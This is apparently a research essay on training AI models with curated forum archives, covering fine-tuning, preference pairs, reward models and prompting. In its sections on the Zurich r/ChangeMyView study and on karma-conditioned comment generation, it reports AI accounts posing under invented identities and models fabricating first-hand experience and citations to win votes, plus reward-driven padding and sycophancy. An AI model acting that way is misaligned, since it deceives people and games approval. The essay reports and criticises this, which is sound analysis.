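*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that a small dataset can be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Human judges considered the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them which style to use. They also left out Stack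 Exchange answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers, and a forum archive would need the same filtering.

Later work has qualified this conclusion. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges preferred a model trained on the 1,000 longest answers from an ordinary dataset to one trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples. Either careful selection matters less than it seemed, or the judges favor long answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding keeps improving with more examples, so fine-tuning can teach more than style.

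A small dataset can also make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used pairs of summaries that people had compared. They fine-tuned models on the better summary in each pair, then trained them on the pairs. Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 examples, they won only 20% of the time, and the model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. The researchers suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill before it provides enough examples to improve it. The two other models could barely summarize before training, and didn't get worse. A finished assistant has many skills to lose, so a developer should be careful about fine-tuning one on a single year's posts.

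Fine-tuning doesn't correct the archive's flaws. Weighting posts based on an audit can balance traits such as length, and an editor can remove personal memories and references to other members, but the model is still trained only on winning posts.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair adds a worse reply to the same context. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a chosen reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, it minimizes

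loss = −log σ(β × (d₁ − d₂))

d₁ = log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x))

d₂ = log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. So d₁ and d₂ measure how much more likely each reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

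At the start, d₁ and d₂ are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is −1 after some training, and β is 0.1 (the value Banerjee and colleagues used), the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. The loss depends only on the difference between d₁ and d₂, so it can fall even if both replies become less likely.

Pairing replies from the same thread removes some of the archive's flaws. Both replies answer the same comment, so the model can't reduce the loss much by learning to write about the archive's most common subjects. But the replies will still differ in length unless the developer matches them for it.

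The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), published in 2022, is a widely used set of pairs from forums. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. A comment counts as the better one only if it was written later than the other and still got a higher score, so it can't have won because it had more time to collect votes. This rule doesn't remove the influence of length, and *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the relative length of the two comments partly predicts which one won.

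Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on SHP, and all three became less helpful. The researchers suggest that Reddit scores also reflect humour and visibility, and that forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Keeping only certain subjects or only pairs with clear score differences didn't solve the problem. Training on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers using explicit guidelines, gave much better results. A curator's choices may be better than votes, but an archive's posts are still forum comments, so they still don't read like an assistant's answers.

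Even HelpSteer3 had little effect with fewer than 800 pairs, and became competitive with AI-generated data only at 10,000. A developer with 2,000 chosen posts could reach 10,000 pairs by comparing each post with five unchosen replies, but five pairs that share a winner provide less information than five with different winners. *VPO* (2024), which uses vote counts in the loss, limits SHP to five comparisons per Reddit post so that a few busy threads don't dominate the data.

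### Unchosen posts aren't necessarily bad

The rest of the thread is an unreliable source of rejected replies, because the curator probably never judged the ones that nobody nominated. Those replies are unlabelled, and they may be as good as the winner. Hebert and colleagues point out that a comment often has several plausible replies.

Radiologists' reports create a similar problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared old reports with radiologists' later readings of the same X-rays. The original reports did not mention an enlarged heart in 14 of the 32 X-rays that showed one, possibly because the doctors were checking something else. A model that treats every unmentioned finding as absent will learn to leave out real ones.

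The chance that an unchosen post is good depends on which unchosen posts the developer samples. Suppose 215 of a forum's 4,300 monthly posts deserve a place in the archive, and the curator accepts 40 of those. A random unchosen post then has only a 4% chance of deserving a place. But most random posts are brief remarks, so comparing them with chosen posts mainly teaches the model to write at length.

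Nominations that the curator rejected are more similar to the winners, so they are more informative. But if 120 of the month's 200 nominations deserved a place and the curator chose 40 of those, half of the 160 rejected ones deserved a place too, and half the pairs would teach the model to avoid good writing. In general, the more the unchosen posts resemble the winners, the more of them will be good.

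*Positive-unlabelled learning* is a way to correct for this. Let α be the share of unchosen posts that are as good as the archive's. For any group of posts, let L be the average penalty when training treats the whole group as bad. The unchosen posts are a mixture of good and bad ones, so

L(unchosen) = α × L(good) + (1 − α) × L(bad)

which rearranges to

(1 − α) × L(bad) = L(unchosen) − α × L(good)

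The developer can't measure L(bad) directly, but can measure L(unchosen) and estimate L(good) from the archive's posts. If α is 0.2, L(unchosen) is 1.0 and L(good) is 2.0, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Using 0.6 as the loss instead of 1.0 removes the 0.4 that came from treating good posts as bad.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* to teach a model to write like a particular person. They treated that person's texts as good examples and other people's texts as unlabelled, because people's preferences overlap. They also kept the corrected penalty from falling below zero, which can happen when a flexible model overfits. Their method doesn't need two replies to the same comment, so it could also use archived posts that stand alone.

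The developer can estimate α by asking the curator to judge a random sample of unchosen posts. If the curator would accept 30 out of 200, α is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%.

The correction assumes that the chosen posts are a random sample of all the good ones, but forum readers are more likely to nominate posts that appear early or are about their favourite subjects. Kobayashi and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that the labelled cases are a random sample within each subtype of a disease. A developer could similarly estimate α separately for each combination of topic, length and position in the thread. But if the archive has no clarifying questions, the developer has nothing to subtract for them, and the model will learn that all such questions are bad.

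Some methods avoid using unchosen posts as bad examples. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents one that can learn from good examples alone. Askell and colleagues mention another option, comparing expert examples with a model's own attempts. With an archive, however, every chosen reply would come from a person and every rejected one from a model, so the model could learn to prefer signs of human authorship, such as typos and childhood stories.

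*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) creates preference pairs from forum replies without using votes or awards. The method represents each reply as a point, with similar replies close together. It then finds the 150 most similar contexts and selects whichever candidate is closer to the replies the community usually gives in them. In seven subreddits, this picked the higher-scoring of two comments 57% to 72% of the time. But an archive is meant to collect exceptional replies, and this method favors typical ones, so it seems better suited to teaching a forum's everyday norms than its best arguments.

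### One thread from start to finish

Suppose a forum member writes: "The city should remove the cycle lane on Mill Road. Hardly anyone uses it, and its supporters just hate drivers." The comment gets five direct replies, all invented here:

| Reply | Posted after | Content | In the archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 hours | Describes the supporters fairly, concedes that few people use the lane in winter, and gives summer figures | Yes |
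| B | 1 hour | "Spoken like someone who has never left a car park." | No |
| C | 3 hours | About as long as A, but gives only the summer figures and insults the lane's opponents | No |
| D | 2 hours | Asks when the council counted the riders | No |
| E | 3 days | As fair and well supported as A, but posted when the thread was nearly dead | No |

The developer first removes usernames and scores, then edits A so that an assistant could truthfully say it. The original mentions the author's neighbours, whose children cycle to school, and the edited version says only that some supporters want a safe route for children.

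Next, two people who don't know which reply won compare A with each of the others, and can call a tie. They prefer A to B and C, consider E as good as A, and disagree about D. The developer therefore doesn't use D or E as rejected replies, and sends both to the curator as possible additions.

B is clearly worse than A, but it is so short and rude that a model would learn little from comparing them. A few such pairs are enough to teach a model to avoid insults. C is much more useful because it has the same subject and length as A. It was also posted two hours before A, so A didn't win by having more time to attract nominations.

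The developer can create another pair by removing the concession about winter from A. Since the two versions of A are otherwise nearly identical, the pair teaches the model to acknowledge evidence against its own conclusion. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly make two versions of an X-ray report, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't.

The finished pairs share a prompt and a chosen reply:

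| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The city should remove the cycle lane on Mill Road. Hardly anyone uses it, and its supporters just hate drivers. |
| Chosen | Some supporters may dislike drivers, but others want a safe route for children. You're right that few people use the lane in winter: the council counted 90 riders a day in January. It counted 600 in June, so I'd look at a full year's figures before deciding. |
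| Rejected, pair 1 (from C) | The council counted 600 riders a day in June, so the lane is obviously popular. People who want to remove it only care about saving a minute on their drive. The city should ignore them and build more lanes like this one. |
| Rejected, pair 2 (edited from A) | Some supporters may dislike drivers, but others want a safe route for children. The lane is also well used: the council counted 600 riders a day in June, so there is no good reason to remove it. |

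Two pairs that share a reply have to go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the model would be tested on a reply it had already seen. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which trains models on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, avoids this by dividing the prompts between the two sets before creating any pairs.

If each thread takes ten minutes to check by hand, 2,000 threads take about 330 hours. A faster approach is to check a few hundred pairs by hand, train a model on them, and have it label further pairs when its confidence passes a threshold. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses such a threshold.

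### A reward model

A reward model can learn from the same pairs. Askell and colleagues trained theirs to minimize

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

where r_good and r_bad are the scores of the better and worse replies. This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the better reply wins. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the better reply leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two.

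Askell and colleagues compared reward models, which learn to score the better text in each pair higher, with models that only imitate the better text. The reward models were much better at picking the better text when quality varied by degree, as it does in summaries. The two methods performed about equally well when texts were simply right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. An archive labels posts only as chosen or unchosen, but their quality varies by degree, so a reward model may well have an advantage.

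The same study also addressed the shortage of examples. The researchers first trained their models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on a small dataset of preferences. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The first stage improved accuracy when the preference dataset had only 500 pairs, though only for models with more than about a billion parameters. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

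Teaching the models to label each text as good or bad in the extra stage worked better than teaching them to rank the two texts. The researchers suspect that models trained to rank have to unlearn some of that ranking when they move to a different dataset. This suggests starting with a large, general collection of preferences and using the archive's pairs only at the end. Other researchers have since trained reward models on Reddit votes alone.

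Training with a reward model lets the language model write in its own words, without having to copy a post's jokes or anecdotes. But it can also amplify the archive's biases. If the reward model gives long replies slightly higher scores, training against it can produce very long ones, since adding words is an easy way to raise the score. The developer can test for this beforehand by padding a reply with empty sentences and checking whether its score rises.

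### A filter for pretraining text

Developers can also use an archive to choose which other texts a model learns from. They train a classifier to distinguish the archive's posts from ordinary web pages, then keep only the pages that it scores highest. For each text, the classifier minimizes

loss = −s × log q − (1 − s) × log(1 − q)

where s is 1 for an archive post and 0 for a web page, and q is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is from the archive.

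*DataComp-LM* (Li and colleagues, 2024) built a filter like this, called the DCLM filter. Its good examples were high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit for simple explanations, and AI-generated answers to instructions. The researchers kept the tenth of web pages that the filter scored highest. Models trained on these pages did better on standard tests than models trained on pages chosen by filters based on more traditional sources, such as Wikipedia.

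The classifier learned from about 200,000 good examples. An archive that gains 480 posts a year would take more than 400 years to supply that many. A simple classifier can work with fewer, but it will mostly learn the archive's vocabulary, so a filter based on The Motte might keep a badly argued essay about immigration and discard a fair-minded discussion of gardening.

Filters can also favour some social groups over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) recreated the filter for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The filter's examples of good writing included web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Among articles from American high school newspapers, it gave higher scores to those from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores were a poor guide to whether news was accurate. A forum's members also share a background,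 and a filter would extend their writing habits to much of the model's training data.

### A written list of criteria

Instead of training on the posts, a developer can work out why the curator chose them and write down the reasons. A judge, usually another language model, then rates replies on each criterion. The total score is

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where c₁ to cₖ are the ratings on the k criteria and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. The developer fits the weights so that the score predicts which posts the curator chose, using the same loss as for the pretraining filter. The score can then replace a reward model, or the developer can simply give the list to the assistant as instructions.

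In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such lists leave out, using 2.8 million texts from fields including fiction, humour, law and mathematics. In one method, they showed a language model some texts with their labels and asked it to propose criteria, then showed it the texts that these criteria misjudged and asked for more criteria. They also looked for criteria that predicted success for irrelevant reasons, such as posting time, and corrected for them.

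On r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction, eight criteria could rank a successful story above an unsuccessful one 61% of the time, and 144 criteria could do so 67% of the time. A model trained directly on people's choices was right 79% of the time. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the longer list achieved about 57% of the trained model's improvement over guessing.

Written criteria worked best for experts' selections and worst for community votes. They predicted which stories made best-of lists as well as the directly trained model did. This is encouraging for curated archives, although The Motte's curator relies heavily on nominations, which are closer to votes.

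Relying on criteria can also change what a model writes. Spangher and colleagues had both scoring models rank the same AI-written stories. The criteria-based model ranked the directly trained model's top choice above about 70% of the stories, but the directly trained model ranked the criteria-based model's top choice above only about 60%. Across thousands of stories, the criteria-based model gave higher scores to dialogue and rising action, while the other gave higher scores to rhythm, ambiguity and voice. The researchers had no human judgements of these stories, so the comparison doesn't show which model was right.

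The main advantage of a list is that the developer can read it. If it includes "makes a joke that regulars will recognize", the developer can delete that line, whereas removing the same preference from a reward model requires new data and more training. A list also needs little data, since a few hundred chosen and unchosen posts are probably enough for a first draft.

### Examples in the prompt

The simplest option is to put several posts, each with the comment it answers, in the prompt before the user's message. The model then predicts its reply given these examples, without any training.

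Askell and colleagues prompted language models with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, to make them behave like a helpful assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. They found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when there are very few examples. The prompt made small models worse at some other tasks but had little effect on how well large models did.

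A long prompt adds computation to every conversation, so Askell and colleagues also trained a model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as with it. This worked better than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt.

The developer can also choose different examples for each conversation. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) used a small set of hand-picked examples to revise scenarios for training dialogues, retrieving the ones closest to each situation in purpose, emotional tone and the speakers' roles. Similarly, when a user makes a factual mistake, an assistant could retrieve a post in which somebody corrects one.

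With so few examples, each one has a large influence, and models may copy irrelevant features of the examples, as Wynn and colleagues found. But the developer can read every example and replace the bad ones in minutes. Training may still teach a community's style better. In Gerard and Volkova's tests, AI judges preferred their trained model to one with examples in its prompt in 60% to 66% of comparisons. The trained model had only 2.8 billion parameters, though, and today's much larger models are better at learning from prompts.

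### What a small archive allows

If slightly under half of the posts are usable, an archive that gains 40 posts a month allows roughly the following:

| Age of archive | Usable replies | Realistic options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | Examples in the prompt, a first list of criteria |
| 3 years | 700 | A tested list of criteria, final training of a reward model that has already learned from other preferences |
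| 10 years | 2,000 | Preference pairs or light fine-tuning of an existing assistant |

A pretraining filter isn't realistic at any of these sizes unless the developer combines many archives. Prompts and criteria are quick and easy to change, so it makes sense to start with them even when the archive is large enough for fine-tuning. If a dozen well-chosen posts in the prompt make the assistant argue worse, the developer should find out why before training on 2,000.

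## What happened when models were trained on community approval

Nobody seems to have published a test of a model trained on an archive that moderators chose. The closest evidence comes from models trained on related signals, mainly deltas and karma. For example, Banerjee and colleagues' three models became less helpful after training on pairs of Reddit comments. The other results are mostly discouraging too, though some of the experiments have serious flaws.

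### A model trained on comments that won deltas

From November 2024 to March 2025, anonymous researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView and counted how many earned deltas. They described the experiment in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), while it was still running. One of their AI commenters was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas before the experiment. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether training a model on a forum's most successful comments makes its own comments more successful there.

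The procedure had five steps:

1. An AI model with web search screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups, balancing the groups by topic and readability.
3. In the first group, three general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) drafted replies after seeing only the post. In the second, the same models also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the third, the fine-tuned GPT-4o drafted the replies.
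4. Each post got 16 drafts, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
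|---|---|---|
| General models | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| General models with personal details | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on delta winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The fine-tuned model did better than people but only about half as well as the general models. The draft doesn't give the size of each group, but if they were equal, each had about 159 posts. The average delta rate of the first and third groups is 12.9%, so the standard error of the difference between them is

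√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/159 + 1/159)) ≈ 0.038

The difference of 7.8 percentage points is about 2.1 standard errors, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two types of commenter were equally persuasive. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half a point to 15 points. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the fine-tuned commenter was less persuasive, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

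The comparison with people favors the AI, because the 2.7% covers every top-level comment, including hastily written ones, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 other drafts.

### Why copying winners could make a model worse

Winning a delta depends partly on luck, so delta winners also regress to the mean. This is why a model trained on persuasive comments can become less persuasive.

Suppose each human comment has its own chance of earning a delta, p, with an average of μ = 2.7% and a standard deviation of c times that average. Comments with a higher p appear among the winners more often, in proportion to p. If people could post the winning comments again under similar posts, the average chance of a second delta would be

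E(p²) / E(p) = μ × (1 + c²)

If the standard deviation equals the average (c = 1), the winners' average is only 5.4%. It would match the general models' 16.8% only if the variation were enormous, with c about 2.3. Even this overestimates what a model could learn, because some of the variation comes from how open-minded the original posters are, which a model can't learn from the comments. A model that imitated delta winners perfectly might therefore be less persuasive than GPT-4o already was.

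Some independent evidence suggests that AI models had already surpassed the people they would be copying. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers compared human comments that had changed someone's opinion on r/ChangeMyView with AI-written ones. They found the AI comments more agreeable and overwhelmingly preferred them.

This means a developer needs an archive whose posts are better than what the assistant would already write, not just better than the forum's other posts. Assistants have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so fewer archives will meet that standard for general persuasiveness. Some may still meet it for narrower skills, such as describing an unpopular view in a way its supporters would accept.

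### Other explanations for the gap

The Zurich experiment can't show that the fine-tuning itself caused the lower delta rate, because the general group's drafts came from three models, while the fine-tuned group's all came from one. If Claude was the most persuasive of the three, the judge could keep picking its drafts. A fairer comparison would have used 16 drafts from an ordinary GPT-4o.

Choosing among 16 drafts also favors models whose drafts vary more in quality. If quality follows a bell curve and the judge always finds the best draft, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If fine-tuning halved the variation without changing the average quality, the best draft would be only 0.88 of the original standard deviations above the mean. The fine-tuned model would look worse in this experiment, even though a single draft from it would be just as good on average.

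The judge is another possible cause. It was a language model and may have preferred drafts that read like a language model's writing. If so, it would have counteracted the fine-tuning by choosing the drafts with the least of the community's style.

The researchers lost 55% of their posts to deletion. People might delete a post because a reply embarrassed them, so the type of reply could affect which posts remained. If it did, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable.

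### Consent and invented identities

The people who argued with these accounts didn't know they were part of an experiment. The researchers first told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the community in late April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

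404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for guessing posters' personal details, in which the researchers falsely told the AI model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully, but its advice wasn't binding.

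The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. After Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

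I don't find the researchers' defence convincing. They could have asked the moderators without telling individual posters, and the moderators told Retraction Watch they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. If the moderators had refused, that would have been a reason to use another method. OpenAI, for instance, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions without posting anything there.

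The deception also makes the delta rates harder to interpret. The moderators released the AI accounts' comments with Reddit's permission, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group, about 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no such appeal to authority.

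An AI model has had none of the personal experiences these comments describe, so much of the accounts' success may have come from lying. An honest assistant might have done worse than both the general models and the fine-tuned one. The general models may have won more deltas partly because they invented more, but readers can't check this because the released comments aren't labeled by group.

The archive is also of little use for studying conversation. The 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never continued a discussion after their first comment. The experiment measured opening arguments, and a model that makes good ones may still handle an objection badly.

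### Karma as a reward

Besides fine-tuning, approval can be used to train a reward model. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained one on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities and used it to train other language models. They wanted the models to "read the room", meaning to fit a reply to its social setting.

The researchers first labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. A reply to a comment with 10 points needed 4, and a reply to one with 1,000 points needed 400. The reward model, which had about a billion parameters, used the conversation to predict this label and was correct for 71% of comments outside its training data.

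Scott and Roberts then used reinforcement learning to train six models to write replies that the reward model scored highly. They trained each model in two ways. One used prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, so Reddit influenced the model only through the reward. The other used Reddit conversations as prompts.

The main reported success is in recognizing humour. All six models improved with both kinds of prompt, by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points. But the test, from *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020), contains equal numbers of jokes and news headlines, so guessing gives 50%, and the best model after training scored 53.5%. *ColBERT* reports 78.6% for a decision tree that used only word counts, although the tree was trained on 160,000 of the test's texts and the models on none.

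The jokes also came mostly from Reddit's joke forums. A model trained on Reddit's approval might have learned to recognize Reddit's writing style, which would help it tell these jokes from HuffPost headlines even if it hadn't learned what makes a joke funny.

The toxicity results were more useful. With ordinary chat prompts, five of the six models became less toxic and the sixth hardly changed. With Reddit prompts, three became more toxic and three became less toxic. A developer who wants to use a forum's preferences may therefore do better to leave the forum's conversations out of the last stage of training.

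### Did karma make the models less truthful?

According to the abstract of *KARMA*, the training reduced factual accuracy "across all conditions". The paper's own results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, don't support this. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Model | Before training | After training with ordinary chats | After training with Reddit conversations |
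|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Nine of the 12 scores were worse after training, but all three Pythia models improved when trained on Reddit conversations, two of them by a large amount.

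I doubt that Pythia 1B and Pythia 70M became more truthful. Pythia 1B has about 14 times as many parameters, yet their truthfulness scores after training differ by only 0.001. They also scored 50.0% and 50.1% on the humour test, which is what guessing would give. The training may have damaged both models in a similar way, and the truthfulness test may happen to favour the resulting answers.

The Falcon and LLaMA models are probably more informative, and their scores fell in all six cases. Scott and Roberts think this happened because social media rewards popular misconceptions, since the scores fell even when the models never saw a Reddit conversation. They rejected the explanation that training had made the models forget facts, because scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by no more than three points. That argument works for Falcon 7B and LLaMA 8B, but not for the Pythia models,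 which had little knowledge to lose because they scored below the 25% expected from guessing even before the training.

The experiment also lacked an important control, so the fall in truthfulness might be due to karma or to the reinforcement learning itself. The researchers could have trained the same models with a reward model built from some other kind of preference, or from Reddit comments with shuffled labels, to see whether truthfulness fell anyway. The result is still a good reason for a developer to test truthfulness before and after training on an archive.

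### A better predictor that trained a worse model

Scott and Roberts also built a second reward model that used the name of the subreddit and the time of each comment. It predicted karma better, ranking a rewarding comment above an unrewarding one 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the first model.

However, training Falcon 1B with this better predictor produced worse results than training it with the original. The model's toxicity score rose from 0.058 before training to 0.100, whereas the original reward model had lowered it to 0.041. The model also became more likely to agree with users regardless of the facts, and its humour score fell slightly below its starting level.

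To see how this can happen, suppose a reward model's score has two parts:

score = m(subreddit, time) + t(conversation, reply)

The first part, m, helps predict karma because comments in some subreddits reach the 40% mark more often than in others. But m is the same for any two replies to the same comment, so it cancels out when they are compared, and only t affects which one the language model learns to write. A reward model that gets most of its accuracy from m may have learned a poor t, and the accuracy figure won't show this.

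The evidence for this effect is thin, because Scott and Roberts tested it on only two models. Results for the second, Pythia 1B, were mixed and included a toxicity score of −0.018, which is impossible if the score is a probability. But the reasoning applies directly to archives. An author's fame and a post's position in the thread may help predict whether a curator chose the post, but neither helps an assistant decide what to write.

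A developer should therefore compare reward models on matched pairs from the same thread, rather than on how well they pick out chosen posts from the whole forum. The developer could also include the subreddit or author when fitting the reward model, so that t doesn't have to account for them, and then score replies using only t.

### Inventing the evidence that wins votes

A third way to use approval is to label every comment with its score during training, then ask the model for a comment with a high score. Gwern Branwen's *Virtual Comments* describes a plan of this kind, which Gwern discussed with members of LessWrong's team in 2024. Authors would see simulated comments on their drafts so that they could deal with obvious criticisms before publishing. A model fine-tuned on LessWrong's posts and comments would be prompted to write high-karma responses as particular members.

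Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, then showed Gwern what a model produced when asked for comments with high scores. LessWrong's members reward strong evidence, such as citations or first-hand experience, so the model, which had none, made it up. In Gwern's example, a simulated Gwern replies to a post about a new technique: "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!"

A comment that truthfully reported 100 failed attempts would be extremely valuable evidence about the technique and would deserve its karma, but writing the comment doesn't make the attempts happen. Gwern compares this problem to one in evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action you would be happiest to learn you had taken.

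Suppose someone posts that cold showers improve concentration, and 100 people reply. Ten have tried it and describe what happened, while the other 90 speculate. Half of the first-hand reports get high karma, but only a tenth of the speculation does. That makes five high-karma reports and nine high-karma speculations, so

P(report | high karma) = 5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

A model trained on these replies without scores would claim to have tried cold showers about 10% of the time. When asked for a high-karma reply, it would make that claim 36% of the time. Most of the human commenters' reports are true, but all of the model's are false, so asking for high-karma replies more than triples how often it fabricates.

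The same thing happens without the karma label. Fine-tuning only on an archive's posts has the same effect as asking for a chosen post, because the model learns how often claims of experience appear in the chosen posts. A reward model trained on the archive would also score such claims higher, whether real or invented, because it can't distinguish the two.

Among other changes, Gwern suggests placing the score after the comment in the training data. The model then writes a comment before predicting its karma, and the software discards comments with low predictions. Gwern's main reason is that it may be too hard for a model to write an excellent comment on the first attempt.

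Selecting drafts by predicted votes wouldn't reduce fabrication by itself. In the cold shower example, the model would write 100 drafts, ten of them with invented experiences. If its predictions matched the members' votes, it would keep five of those ten and nine of the other 90, so 36% of the remaining comments would still be false. The advantage is that the developer can remove the invented drafts before the selection.

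Gwern also suggests asking for random karma values, or generating comments at every combination of karma and agreement (LessWrong has separate votes for the two) and showing authors the whole grid. Random values would bring the rate of invented experience back towards 10%, but would lose much of the benefit of knowing which comments people liked. The grid at least lets an author see that the most impressive comment might be the least reliable. But if another model then picks the best comment from the grid, the problem may return.

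Treating claims of experience and citations separately seems more promising. The developer can edit claims of experience out of the training examples and reject any draft that contains one. Citations are harder to handle because some are real and useful. A second model with web access can check whether each source supports the claim, and the developer can reward only the citations that pass.

Even after both steps, training will reinforce whatever else wins approval. If members also upvote precise numbers and confident predictions, the model will tend to invent those next. The developer should therefore regularly read the highest-scoring drafts, where new kinds of fabrication are most likely to appear.

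### Picking up a forum's style

In the mildest case, a model learns little more than how a community writes. *Reading Safety*, a small open-source project, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 13,500 documents about AI safety, from sources including research blogs. The project reported that the model became somewhat more aware of safety concerns and tended to structure its answers like LessWrong posts, with definitions and assumptions at the start, but that the effect was otherwise limited.

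This is only the developer's impression, since the project hasn't released the transcripts or evaluations it promised. The training data also didn't include how readers had received the documents. But the project used nearly three times as many documents as The Motte's archive has posts, so anyone who fine-tunes a large model on that archive in the same way shouldn't expect much more than a change of style.

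A smaller model can pick up worse habits. Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on political posts from r/ChangeMyView, which they picked for their subject and not for any deltas. They used automated tools to score the model's arguments and the original human posts from 0 to 1:

| | Respect | Compassion | Curiosity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
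| Fine-tuned model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Model with examples in its prompt | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The fine-tuned model was a little less respectful and compassionate than the people it had learned from. Churina and Jaidka report a large increase in toxicity, but the averages and standard deviations in their table imply a small one, about 0.2 standard deviations. The two models differed more clearly from each other. The model that only had examples in its prompt was much less toxic than the fine-tuned one, though also less compassionate, and its lower toxicity is another reason to try prompting before fine-tuning.

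Gerard and Volkova had a more positive result with preference pairs built from the replies a community typically accepts. They applied their method to communities where nobody had collected preferences, including support forums for people with eating disorders and Russian-language forums that document conflict. Human annotators and experts on those communities preferred the resulting models' replies to those of models fine-tuned or prompted in the usual ways.

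The judges assessed whether the replies were appropriate and sounded authentic in that community, which is close to what the method trains for. This suggests that training on approval can teach a model to fit in, but fitting in can be the wrong goal for an assistant. A reply that sounds authentic on an eating disorder forum may repeat a belief that keeps members ill, and Gerard and Volkova warn against treating what a community accepts as what it endorses.

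## Testing whether the archive helped

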